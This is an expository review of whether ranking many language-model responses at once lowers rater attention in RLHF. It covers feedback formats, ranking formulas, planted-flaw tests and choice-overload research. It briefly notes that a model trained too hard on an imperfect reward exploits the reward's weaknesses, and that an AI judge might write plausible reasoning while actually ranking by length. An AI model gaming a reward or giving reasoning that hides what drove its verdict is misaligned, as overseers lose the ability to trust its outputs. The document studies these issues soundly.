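# Rater attention when many model responses are ranked at once

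## Ranking many responses at once, and the argument against it

Developers train language models partly on human judgements of quality, because a model can give many answers to the same prompt and most prompts have no answer key. They ask people which answers they prefer and train the model to give answers of that kind. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on answers that people have written. They then sample several responses to each prompt, have a rater judge them, and fit a reward model to the judgements. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been changed to produce a single number, and it learns to give higher numbers to the responses that raters prefer. Finally, the developers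 train the original model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point, because too much training on an imperfect score leads the model to exploit the score's weaknesses.

The rater takes part only in the second stage, but the reward model, which is trained only on what raters recorded, then scores many responses that no person sees. The rater may also be an AI judge, a language model that developers use to score, compare or rank responses.

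Teams most commonly show raters two responses at a time, but some show more. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rank between four and nine. A rater with nine long answers on the screen may read two or three of them closely and skim the rest. A reward model fitted to the resulting ranking can't distinguish judgments based on close reading from those based on skimming.

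### What each format records

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot how to get a refund for a cancelled flight, and the model produces four candidate responses. Response A is correct and clear. B is correct but rambling. C reads well but cites a regulation that does not exist. D explains how to cancel a hotel booking. A careful rater would rank them A, B, C, D. The question the rater has to answer determines how much of that order is available to train the reward model. In the table, K is the list length, the number of responses the rater sees in one task.

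| Format | The rater's task | What the record holds | Pairs settled, of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Pick the better of two responses | A over B | 1 |
| Best-of-K choice | Name the best of K responses | A over B, C and D | 3 |
| Best-and-worst choice | Name the best and the worst | A over B, C and D; B and C over D | 5 |
| Full ranking | Order all K responses | A, B, C, D | 6 |
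| Single rating | Score one response without seeing the others | For instance A 6, B 5, C 5, D 1 | 5, as B and C tie |

Picking the best and worst of four responses settles five of the six pairs with only two choices. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) gives this count, and the pair left open is the middle two. In the refund example, those are B and C, and comparing them would have marked down the answer with the invented regulation against one that is merely long-winded.

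Single ratings are the only format in the table that needs no second response, and they can record that every answer was bad, but raters struggle to give them consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the technique to text, turned to comparisons after finding that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. The best measurement of the difference comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, in which crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. When the same worker rated the same term twice on a nine-point scale, the two ratings differed 37% of the time. With three judgements per term, best-and-worst choices among four terms were as reliable as the rating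 scale was with ten. A reader can take in four words at a glance, though, so the result may not hold for four pages of advice on refunds.

Rankings don't show how far apart responses are in quality. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a study of training on ranked lists, gives the example of three responses with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and another three with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both lists yield the same ranking. A response ranked last may therefore be dangerous or only slightly less polished than the others.

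### The case for long lists

People who collect rankings mostly justify showing many responses at once by the reading time it saves. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four responses, reasoning that more options let a person "amortize the cost of reading and understanding the prompt". The prompt may be a whole article for the model to summarise, and reading it just to compare two short summaries would be wasteful.

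The second attraction is the number of pairs a ranking provides. A full ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. To compare those 36 pairs separately, raters would have to read the prompt 36 times and 72 responses, counting repeats. To produce one ranking, a rater reads the prompt once and nine responses, provided they can keep nine answers in mind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point with five responses and ten pairs, and adds that ranked lists suit training methods that already sample a group of responses to each prompt.

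Most of the 36 pairs follow from others, however, so the rater does not judge each one separately. A rater who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. One misplaced response can therefore make up to eight pairs wrong.

Ranking many responses at once looks even more efficient with an AI judge. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) trained simulated robot arms on rankings from a model that ordered three, four or five images at a time by progress on the task. They note that such a model ranks the whole set in one query and can do so repeatedly without the fatigue that limits people. On each of their three tasks, at least one of the list lengths matched or beat the pairwise methods. However, they did not assume that longer lists were better, because a longer list may contain images that are hard to tell apart and gives the judge more to consider together.

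In *LiPO*, too, results improved as lists grew, and the paper's favoured method improved with every increase in length. But no one read those lists. The labels came from a separate model that compared every pair of responses. The experiment therefore measures the value of a longer list when every response has received the same scrutiny, and it is uncertain whether one rater facing the whole list would give that.

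Two theoretical papers examine how many judgements a learner needs if each judgement names only the winner of a set. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) shows that finding the best item takes no fewer judgements with larger sets than with pairs, but that having the top few items ranked does reduce the number. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) shows that larger sets don't help with putting all the items in order either. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, compared winner-only judgements with full rankings and found winner-only learning intrinsically harder. The number of judgements it needs depends on how rarely the least successful item wins. In the refund example, if A nearly always wins, a thousand best-of-four choices will give almost no information about whether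 C is better than D.

On these results, the statistical gain from a longer list comes from the places below the first. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that learning from rankings needs fewer samples as more options are ranked. Earlier guarantees did not improve with length and could even get worse. Their proof, like the others, assumes an idealised rater who picks the eighth-best response as competently as the best. If real raters do not, the extra places may add much less information than the number of pairs suggests.

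### From a ranking to a score

Two formulas turn judgements into something a reward model can learn from. Write r(A) for the score that the reward model gives response A, and w(A) = exp(r(A)) for what Xiao and Zhu (2026), in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call its worth. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

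Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives 0.73.

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to a ranking by treating it as a series of choices. The rater picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on down. For three responses:

P(A, then B, then C) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C))

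Suppose the reward model gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their worths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The chance that the rater picks A first is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. Once A is picked, the chance of picking B next is 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. Only C is left for last place, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. The order A, C, B has a probability of 0.18, and the reverse order C, B, A has a probability of 0.02. Training adjusts the scores to make the rankings that raters gave more probable.

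Many developers split the ranking into pairs instead of using the staged version, then apply Bradley-Terry to each pair and average the results. Xiao and Zhu present this as the straightforward method. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that both methods recover the right scores given enough data, and that the staged version makes better use of each ranking. They assume that raters behave as Plackett-Luce describes.

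Neither method shows how good the responses are in absolute terms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that listwise models learn an absolute scale, but this cannot be true of Plackett-Luce, because adding ten points to every score multiplies every worth by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

For long lists, it matters more that both formulas use one scale from top to bottom. In the example, A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, so both pairs get the same probability, 0.73, and the same weight in training. Neither formula accounts for whether the rater compared B with C later, or after less reading. Suppose raters read all three openings, see that A is good, and order the other two more or less at random. Half the records then put B above C, so equal scores for B and C fit best. The reward model learns that inventing a regulation is no worse than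 rambling, although no rater ever formed a view on it. If raters instead lean towards C because it reads better, the reward model learns to score the invention higher, and collecting more rankings of the same sort will only reinforce this.

The share of training data exposed to this problem grows quickly as rankings get longer. If the lower places are everything below the top two, then one of the six pairs in a ranking of four falls entirely within them. In a ranking of nine, 21 of the 36 pairs do, which is more than half.

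### The argument in five steps

Put together, these points make an argument against long lists:

1. As lists grow, raters examine a smaller share of each list.
2. The responses they examine least end up in the lower places, whose order is therefore less reliable.
3. Training treats the lower places as if they were as reliable as the top.
4. Rare failures, meaning serious faults that a model shows in a small fraction of its responses, are among the responses that raters examine least.
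5. So judgements from long lists teach a model little about rare failures.

Each step is open to evidence, though of rather different kinds.

Eye trackers, or logs of scrolling and reading time, could show whether raters examine a smaller share of the responses when the list is longer. The test has to keep the material the same and vary only K, the number of responses, because someone who skims nine legal memos may well read nine jokes to the end. If reading time rose in proportion to K and was spread across all the responses, that would be strong evidence against the claim. A falling share would support it, although a rater who reads five of nine responses has still read more than one who reads four of four.

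Responses that a rater neglects do not necessarily end up at the bottom. The rater could also put them in the middle or leave them in the order in which the screen showed them. To find out, a researcher would need to compare how closely the rater read each response with where the rater ranked it. To measure reliability, the researcher would have other raters, or the same rater a month later, rank the same lists, and would count how often they agree at each place. Low agreement near the bottom would not be enough to show neglect, because the responses there may be equally poor, in which case closer reading would not separate them. Lists with a known correct order avoid this problem. The researcher would also need to measure agreement at the top, because the argument requires rankings to get noisier further down the list, and raters disagree about the top too. In the 2019 study, the researchers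 made best-of-four choices themselves on two of their tasks and agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

The formulas partly settle the claim about training, since in their plain form they do not adjust for place. Some methods do. Liu, Qin and colleagues favour one in *LiPO* that weights each pair by the places its two responses hold in the model's own current ordering. By their formula, the pair in seventh and eighth place counts for about a twentieth as much as the pair in first and second when the label gaps are equal. They chose the weights to optimise a standard measure of ranking quality, not to guard against careless raters, but the weights still reduce the influence of the bottom of the list. Where developers do use equal weights, no one has yet shown that this does harm. An experimenter could test this by shuffling the lower places on purpose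 and measuring how much worse the reward model becomes. If it hardly changes, equal weighting does little harm in practice.

The step about rare failures seems the weakest, because a failure can appear anywhere in a list. D, the answer about hotels, is a visible failure, so a rater who spends five seconds on it and puts it last has judged it correctly. C is a hidden failure, one that only careful reading or checking reveals, and since it reads well it could end up in first place, among the responses that got the most attention. The argument works only if the failures raters examine briefly are also the ones they miss, and that need not be true. To test this, researchers could plant known failures of both kinds in lists of different lengths, then record how long raters look at them and where they rank them.

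Even if the other steps hold, the conclusion does not necessarily follow. A model might still learn something about failures from unreliable lower rankings, though slowly, because errors average out over enough prompts unless they lean one way, for instance towards fluent but invented answers. The claim that a model learns little from these rankings also needs a comparison with some other use of the same labour. The most direct test would be to give equal rater hours to rankings of nine responses, pairwise comparisons and single ratings, train a model on each set of judgements, and count each model's serious failures.

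## What counts as having evaluated a response

The argument against long lists begins with the claim that raters examine a smaller share of the responses as the list grows. Whether this is true depends on what counts as examining a response. A rater can look at a response, consider it as a serious contender, read it closely, or let its content affect the verdict. These often go together, but a rater can do any of the first three without the last. The last matters most for training because the reward model learns only from the verdict.

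### Looking, considering, reading and using

Looking is the easiest part to observe. The eye sees only about 1% of the visual field in fine detail at any moment, as Wedel, Pieters and van der Lans (2022) explain in *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, so people have to look directly at text to read it, and a camera can record where they look. But people can look at something and not notice it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The researchers had faded a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it because they were searching for something else, although 12 of them had looked straight at it. A rater who is judging whether an answer is friendly and well organised could miss an invented regulation in the same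 way.

In economics and marketing research, a person's consideration set is the options they seriously weigh, out of all those on offer. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, give the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best item there. That person passes over a better item on the second page without ever having judged it worse. Similarly, a rater may put a response in eighth place because they weighed it and disliked it, or because they never weighed it and had to put it somewhere.

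Choices can sometimes reveal whether a rater considered an option they didn't pick. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that a consideration set stays the same when an option outside it is removed. So if removing an unchosen option changes the choice, the person must have been considering that option. Suppose a rater picks A from the four refund answers, but picks B once a researcher removes D, the answer about hotels. The rater must have considered D. If the rater still picks A, the researcher can't tell whether the rater ignored D or considered it and preferred A. A rater who considers everything and has stable preferences will never switch in this way, so the method cannot confirm that the most careful raters considered every answer.

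*What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (2021) uses price changes as another way to estimate how often shoppers consider each product. If shoppers consider every product, raising A's price should increase B's sales by as much as the same rise in B's price increases A's sales. If many shoppers turn to B only when A disappoints them, the two effects will differ, and the difference helps with the estimate.

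Close reading takes effort as well as time. Gabaix (2018), in *Behavioral Inattention*, a survey of the economics of attention, describes a bored student who watches an 80-minute lecture and learns very little. He suggests a formula of this kind:

m = 1 − exp(−αMT)

Here T is the time spent, M is mental effort, α is a constant, and m is what Gabaix calls effective attention, which runs from 0 to 1. If effort is zero, m is zero no matter how long the lecture lasts.

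Effort is hard to measure, so economists estimate m from behaviour, dividing how strongly a person's choice responds to a change in the facts by how strongly a fully attentive person's would. Gabaix cites work by Lacetera, Pope and Sydnor on used-car auctions, where buyers reacted fully to the first digit of a car's mileage but gave the remaining digits a weight of 0.69. They treated a car with 12,345 miles as if it had about 11,618, even though all of them could see the full number and most could probably have repeated it.

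### Stopping at good enough

*Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), the Nobel lecture of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, offers an explanation of why people leave options unexamined. In Simon's account, a person forms an aspiration about how good an option to look for, then stops searching and takes the first option that meets it. He called this satisficing. The aspiration rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce, so a rater who has worked through several poor lists may settle for an answer that would have seemed inadequate an hour earlier.

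A rater who stops at the first acceptable response may miss a better one. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) considers the same problem for a homeowner who would accept any offer above $15,000 but would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of Simon's replies is that the seller may have to answer each offer before seeing the next. A rater with nine responses on the screen doesn't have that constraint, and stops early because reading the rest takes time and effort.

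In a best-of-K choice, a rater who satisfices can stop at the first response that seems good enough. In a full ranking, the rater must still place the other responses, and may settle for an order that merely looks reasonable. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, studied something similar in surveys. In 1980 interviewers asked a sample of Americans to rate the importance of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 11% did so for all but one or two. These answers affected the survey's apparent results. The correlation between valuing self-direction and valuing conformity was −0.12 among all respondents, but it strengthened to as much as −0.47 as the researchers removed the people who distinguished least between the qualities.

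Krosnick and Alwin had no direct measure of effort, so they could not rule out that some of those people sincerely thought all 13 qualities were equally important. Respondents with less education varied their ratings less, which fits the idea that the task was demanding. Parents varied their ratings no more than people without children, which does not fit the idea that people put more effort into rating subjects they care about.

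If a rater gives nine responses the same score, the identical ratings are a sign that something may be wrong. A ranking without ties removes that sign, because a rater who had no preference or was bored still submits a complete order, which records a preference in all 36 pairs.

### What attention means in an AI judge

In listwise judging, the model receives all K responses together, so it processes every one, whereas a person might never scroll down to the ninth. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a typical language model, each layer updates every token's numbers by mixing in information from that token and earlier ones. The attention weights are the proportions of that mixture.

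The model scores each available token by how relevant it is to the current token. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, using the same formula as the first choice in the Plackett-Luce model, so the most relevant tokens get the largest weights.

The judge's attention weights show where information could have moved inside the network, which can differ from what decided the verdict. A large model computes many separate sets of weights in each of dozens of layers, so no single figure measures its attention to response C. By the later layers, the numbers stored at a word in C may already include information from response B. A token can also have a large weight and contribute almost nothing, if the information the layer takes from it is close to zero.

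Many AI judges also write out their reasoning before they give a ranking. Reading that reasoning is like asking a person what they know. Gabaix points out that an economist can tell a survey interviewer the current interest rate and still ignore it when buying a sweater. A judge could likewise write a sensible sentence about each of nine responses and then rank them by length. The judge could also rank a response lower for a flaw it left out of its written reasoning.

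The third kind of evidence is how much the verdict changes when a researcher changes one response and repeats the judgment. Of the three, only this kind means the same thing for a person and a model.

### A working definition

**A rater has evaluated a response to the extent that changing the response's quality would change the rank the rater gives it.** This definition borrows from Gabaix's measure but does not come from a published source. Both people and AI judges can evaluate a response only partly, and they can evaluate some aspects of its quality while missing others.

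Suppose the traveller asked about the refund in English and one response is in Portuguese. The rater reads one line and ranks the response last. The judgement is sound even though the rater read very little, because the same answer in English would have ranked higher. Correcting a detail in the Portuguese text would not change its rank, and should not, since the traveller couldn't read it either way. But if two responses were in Portuguese, reading one line of each would not be enough to decide which was worse, and a full ranking requires that decision.

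A rater who reads nine responses from start to finish and then ranks them by length has evaluated very little besides length, even though the rater would score very well on any measure of looking or reading time. Replacing a true statement with a false one of the same length would not lower a response's rank, and adding a paragraph of padding would raise it.

A rater who stops after the first page of a two-page response is an intermediate case, having evaluated only part of it. If the response opens well but has a serious error on its second page, the rater will rank it higher than if the same error had been on the first.

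Two responses of equal quality have no correct order, so a careful rater can order them at random. The rater has still evaluated both, as long as making either one worse would lead the rater to rank it below the other. The definition therefore doesn't require raters to agree, or to find a difference between equally good responses.

### Planting a flaw

To apply this definition, a researcher takes a sound response and makes a second version that is identical except for one flaw, such as a wrong deadline for claiming the refund. Half the raters, chosen at random, see the list with the sound version, and the other half see it with the flawed version in the same position on the screen. The researcher then compares the average rank of the two versions.

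The researcher needs a benchmark for the size of the fall. Gabaix describes two ways to find out how a fully attentive person would act: making the relevant information plain and observing experts. Here, the researcher could point out the flaw to a separate group of raters, or have specialists rank the list with plenty of time. Suppose the specialists' average place for the response falls from second to sixth, and the ordinary raters' falls from second to third. The ordinary raters then reacted a quarter as strongly as fully attentive raters would. Perhaps a quarter of them caught the flaw and reacted fully, or all of them reacted mildly. The researcher could tell which from the individual rankings, because in the first case most raters would leave the response near second place and the rest would put it near sixth.

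Several precautions follow from the cases above and from research on attention:

- Some raters should see a harmless edit of the same size, in case any change to the text moves the response.
- The flaw has to be serious enough to put the response below its neighbours. An excellent answer with a small slip may deserve to stay first.
- The rest of the response should be sound. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024), a review, notes that noticing one abnormality in an image can make radiologists less likely to notice others.
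- A response that is already last cannot fall, so the researcher has to improve it and see whether it rises. This matters a good deal for an argument about the lower places.

In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave physicians four radiology reports to interpret and measured how many detected an item planted in one of them, either a medical finding in the wrong place or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. The ranking test requires more, because a rater who spots the flaw must also rank the response lower.

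A flawed response may keep its rank because the rater saw the flaw and didn't mind. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) shows that people's reactions to a changed feature can be a poor guide to their preferences, because they attend to some features much more than others. Warning raters about wrong deadlines would not solve this, because Conlon found that telling people a feature's value greatly increased their attention to the feature, even when they already knew its value. It would be better to wait until raters have submitted their rankings and then ask them which responses contained errors.

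An AI judge can rank both versions of the list because a fresh run has no memory of the last one, though the researcher should repeat each run in case the verdict varies by chance. A person would probably recognise the list the second time, so a test with people has to compare groups. It can show how well raters evaluate a kind of response on average, but not whether a rater evaluated the responses in any single ranking.

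### What gaze, time and agreement can show

Planting flaws is laborious, and most existing evidence consists of eye movements, timings and agreement between raters. These are most useful for showing that a rater did not evaluate a response. If a rater's eyes never landed on a response, its wording cannot have affected the verdict, although its length and layout might have. Looking at a response is only weak evidence of having evaluated it, as the gorilla experiment shows. Wedel and colleagues regard eye movements as a good guide to visual attention in most natural tasks, but note that inferring people's goals or feelings from them usually requires further measures and assumptions. Gaze may also influence choice. In *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, Thomas, Molter and Krajbich (2021) found that models in which looking at an item raises its value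 explained choices best. A long look at the winning response might therefore have helped it win, as well as being a sign of careful reading.

Timing is a cruder check. At an ordinary silent reading speed of 240 words a minute, nine responses of 400 words each take about 15 minutes to read. A rater who submits a ranking after three minutes has not read them all closely. Taking 20 minutes doesn't prove that a rater has, because they may have spent 15 of those minutes on two responses or stopped to do something else.

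Agreement between raters shows that something other than chance is guiding them, but not what it is. Raters who all ranked by length would agree perfectly. Their rankings could also match a known correct order, if the better answers happened to be longer.

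## Choice overload: what the experiments measured

The best-known evidence that people have trouble with long lists comes from shopping. Choice overload is the hypothesis that more options can make people less willing to choose, or less satisfied with what they chose. The experiments mainly recorded whether people chose anything and how they felt about it afterwards, and seldom how many options they had examined. They are therefore weak evidence that a rater with nine responses on the screen will neglect most of them.

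### The jam study

In 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published an experiment in an upscale Californian grocery store. They set out either 6 or 24 exotic jams on a tasting table and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that 60% of passers-by stopped at the display of 24 jams and 40% at the display of six. But 30% of those who stopped at the small display bought a jam, compared with 3% at the large one. That works out to about 12 buyers per 100 passers-by for the small display and about 2 for the large one.

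The jam result is about whether shoppers bought a jam. Someone who left without one may have considered all 24 and found the choice too hard, or may have glanced at three and lost interest, and the sales figures would be the same in both cases.

In another experiment, Iyengar and Lepper had people choose a chocolate from either six or 30 options and rate their satisfaction with it. Those who chose from 30 gave an average rating of 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those who chose from six. The group with 30 options found choosing more enjoyable, but also more difficult and frustrating. When the researchers offered a box of chocolates in place of money as payment, 12% of that group took it, compared with 48% of the group with six.

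A third experiment measured the quality of people's work. Students could write an essay on a topic from a list of either 6 or 30. With the short list, 74% handed in an essay, against 60% with the long one, and their essays were better. Even here, the researchers graded the essays and not the choice of topic, whereas choosing is all a rater does.

### Two meta-analyses

In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 people. The small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. They measured each effect as the difference between the small-set and large-set groups, in standard deviations, with positive numbers indicating overload. The effect was 0.77 in the jam study and 0.88 in the chocolate study, both large. The mean across all 63 conditions was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to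 0.12. When Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket, the effect was also 0.02.

Effects in opposite directions can average to zero, and the results varied more than chance would explain. In one experiment that compared 4 chocolates with 16, people with no ideal chocolate in mind showed overload, with an effect of 0.72. People who had one did better with more choice, with an effect of −0.36. But removing the six highest and six lowest results eliminated most of the variation and left the mean at zero. Journal articles were also more likely than unpublished manuscripts to report overload, which suggests that the published record somewhat overstates it.

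Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analyzed 99 observations of 7,202 people and came to a different conclusion. They identified four conditions that affect whether a large set causes overload, and found a significant overall effect after accounting for them. They also found that researchers could use any of four outcomes interchangeably to measure overload: satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice, and the likelihood of switching to another option later.

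The two teams had already argued about this in 2010, when Chernev and his co-authors objected that an overall average combines conditions too different to compare. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011) answered in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload* by removing every condition in which people had prior preferences, expertise or too little time. The mean effect in the remaining 56 conditions was 0.04. They also argued that lacking strong prior preferences cannot be enough to produce overload, because people lacked them in 58 of the original 63 conditions. They warned that if defenders of the hypothesis keep adding exceptions, no result could count against it.

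The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Both teams accept that the effect differs from one situation to another, and neither offers a number of options at which overload begins. In the 2010 data, the size of the large set did not predict the size of the effect. What matters more for raters, then, is the four conditions:

- Choice set complexity is about how the options compare in value. Overload is more likely when many options are attractive, none is clearly best, and each has features that the others lack.
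- Decision task difficulty covers the number of attributes that describe each option, the time available, the layout, and whether people must justify their choice. In one experiment, choosing from 30 pencils instead of six produced no overload when the pencils had one attribute (−0.12) and a good deal when they had six (0.81).
- Preference uncertainty is about whether people know what they want and how well they know the kind of thing on offer.
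- The decision goal is what people are trying to do. Overload is more likely when they have to commit to one option than when they are browsing, and when they want to spend as little effort as possible.

### A peak that moves

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, start from the idea that more options help up to a point and then hurt. They argue that this point differs between people and tasks. Time limits probably lower it, and familiarity with the products raises it.

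Suppose one group of shoppers is happiest with 10 options and another with 20. An experiment that compares 6 options with 24 will tend to find overload in the first group and the opposite in the second. If it compares 2 options with 4, both groups will prefer more, and if it compares 40 with 60, both will prefer fewer. Results should therefore differ most at middling list lengths. If the conditions changed only how steeply satisfaction rises and falls, and not where it peaks, results would differ least near the peak, where the curve is almost level.

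Zhang and Xu proved that, for the families of curves they considered, disagreement can be greatest in the middle only if the curve has a peak and the peak moves. They found this pattern of disagreement in the published experiments and took it as strong evidence that choice overload exists. A moving peak would also help explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues, who fitted one curve to all their results, could account for only about 2% of the variation. However, the argument depends on the same published effects, and it does not show where the peak would lie for a person ranking chatbot answers.

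Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments* used records from a food delivery platform, where a growing selection brought in new customers but made people order less often. The larger jam display also attracted more visitors and sold less. But Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem* describes a survey in six countries in which people complained of too little choice much more often than too much. Russian participants reported overload only 6% of the time, and Indian participants 5%.

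### From shoppers to raters

Much of the measured effect may come from shoppers who leave without buying. UCLA Anderson Review reports a 2020 experiment on Alibaba's shopping sites in which shoppers received follow-up messages showing one to four products. Messages with two products led to the most purchases. The researchers attributed about two-thirds of the drop in purchases with larger sets to people who never began a new search. Raters have to submit a ranking, so they can't respond this way unless they skip the task or quit.

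Satisfaction and regret also apply poorly to raters. A rater who puts response A first has no further dealings with it, unlike someone who picks a chocolate and then eats it. Raters are more like people choosing for others, and the usual finding reverses for such choices. Misuraca and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Polman in which people choosing wines, ice-cream flavours or school courses were more satisfied with larger sets when choosing for others, but more satisfied with smaller sets when choosing for themselves.

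The lists also differ in length. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine responses at a time, which is about the size of the *small* sets in these experiments. Only three of the 63 conditions in the 2010 meta-analysis had a large set of 12 options or fewer. Two of them, with chocolates and red wine, compared 3 options with 12 and found slightly negative effects. The third, by Haynes, compared 3 products with 10 and had an effect of 0.48, but Haynes found overload only when he limited people's time.

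Counting options may be the wrong comparison, though, because a long response contains much more to consider than a jam, which has only a flavour and a label. Nine responses of 400 words each come to 3,600 words. Early researchers on information overload measured the burden as the number of options multiplied by the number of attributes, and by a similar measure nine long answers could be a heavier load than 24 jams. Whether that load would produce overload depends on the four conditions.

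Choice set complexity is probably high when a rater ranks nine answers from the same model to the same prompt, because the answers are likely to be similar in quality and to differ in ways that are hard to trade off. For example, one may give the deadline for claiming a refund, while another explains what to do if the airline refuses. One outstanding option would make the choice easier for a shopper, or for a rater who only has to pick the best answer, but a rater who has to rank all nine would still have to sort the other eight.

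Decision task difficulty fits rating work best, at least where raters are short of time. Long answers differ in accuracy, completeness, tone, length and safety, and a rater may have to weigh all of these at once. The rater is also under time pressure if the employer pays per ranking or sets an hourly target. Inbar and colleagues tested time pressure by asking people to choose from 6 or 30 chocolates. The effect was 1.21 when people felt rushed and 0.08 when they did not, although each figure comes from only 21 people. An employer who pays by the hour and sets no target would remove much of the time pressure.

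Preference uncertainty varies from rater to rater. Written guidelines may describe what a good answer looks like, which gives raters something like the ideal chocolate, but raters can't use them to check whether a regulation exists. A specialist in air passenger rights would know what to look for in the refund answers, while a generalist might have no firm basis for preferring one to another.

Raters' goals partly match those that make choice overload more likely. Raters have to commit to an order and cannot just browse, but whether they also want to minimise effort depends on their pay, checks on their work and how seriously they take it.

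A rater ranking nine long answers on an unfamiliar subject under time pressure meets most of the conditions for choice overload, while a specialist with plenty of time meets far fewer. But these conditions predict dissatisfaction, regret and reluctance to choose, which are different from leaving responses unread.

### Overload without neglect, and neglect without overload

Choice overload is a reaction to having to choose, while thin evaluation is choosing without letting the content of the options affect the choice, and either can occur without the other. A rater could read all nine responses twice, find the last few comparisons miserable, doubt the result and still rank them accurately. Another could read two responses, order the remaining seven by their opening lines and feel no discomfort.

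Misuraca and colleagues describe a study of students looking for jobs in their final year of college. Students who tended to look for the best possible option found jobs with salaries 20% higher than those who settled for a good enough option, yet they were less satisfied and more regretful. Asking the students how they felt about their search would have given a misleading idea of how well they had done it.

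Layout can also reduce overload. Mogilner and colleagues found that sorting a large set of products into categories helped just as much when the category labels were meaningless, such as A and B, as when they described the products. Grouping nine responses into three columns on a rating screen might likewise make the task feel easier, but that would not show that raters had read more of the responses.

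People may avoid overload by neglecting options, which Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest is one reason overload so often fails to appear. When a set is large, people use shortcuts such as satisficing (taking the first option that is good enough) or eliminating every option that fails on one feature. Jacoby, who first proposed the information overload hypothesis, later concluded that in most real situations people stop well before they overload themselves. This is usually sensible for a shopper, who loses little by ignoring 20 jams if the twenty-first is good.

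People may avoid overload by ignoring options, so the average effect could be near zero even if many of them ignored most of a long list. The near-zero average could therefore be consistent with the first step of the argument against long lists, the claim that raters examine a smaller share as lists grow. It would count against that claim if ignoring most of a list always made people feel overloaded. The average is equally consistent with shoppers who examined everything and coped well. Few of the experiments recorded what people did before they chose, so the results alone can't show which explanation is right.

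Findings about information and time support the argument better, because they concern how people use information rather than how they feel about choosing. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite two studies from 2004 in which people given more information made less informed choices, presumably because they couldn't process it all. Misuraca and colleagues report that people under time pressure work faster and may limit how much information they use. However, the measure of information behind the first finding depends more on the number of attributes and how they vary than on the number of options. Four long answers might therefore cause raters more trouble than nine short ones.

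Choice overload research gives the first step only weak, indirect support. It makes it plausible that hurried raters neglect some responses when the answers are long and similar, but it doesn't show that the share they examine falls as K rises from four to nine. Asking raters whether nine responses felt like too many wouldn't settle the matter, because those who had skimmed seven of them might honestly say no.

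## How people spread their attention over long lists

Unlike sales figures and satisfaction ratings, eye tracking shows which options a person looked at before choosing. In experiments with pictures, people look at a smaller share of the options as the list grows, as the first step of the argument against long lists predicts. But the people in these experiments only had to pick one option and could recognise each one at a glance, unlike raters ranking nine long answers.

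### One snack from as many as 36

The most detailed measurements come from Thomas and colleagues, who had 49 people each choose a snack 200 times. Each screen showed photographs of 9, 16, 25 or 36 snacks in a square grid, and people could take as long as they liked. Afterwards they rated all 80 snacks in the experiment from −3 to 3. They had reason to choose carefully, because they had fasted for at least four hours and would have to eat one of the snacks they had picked.

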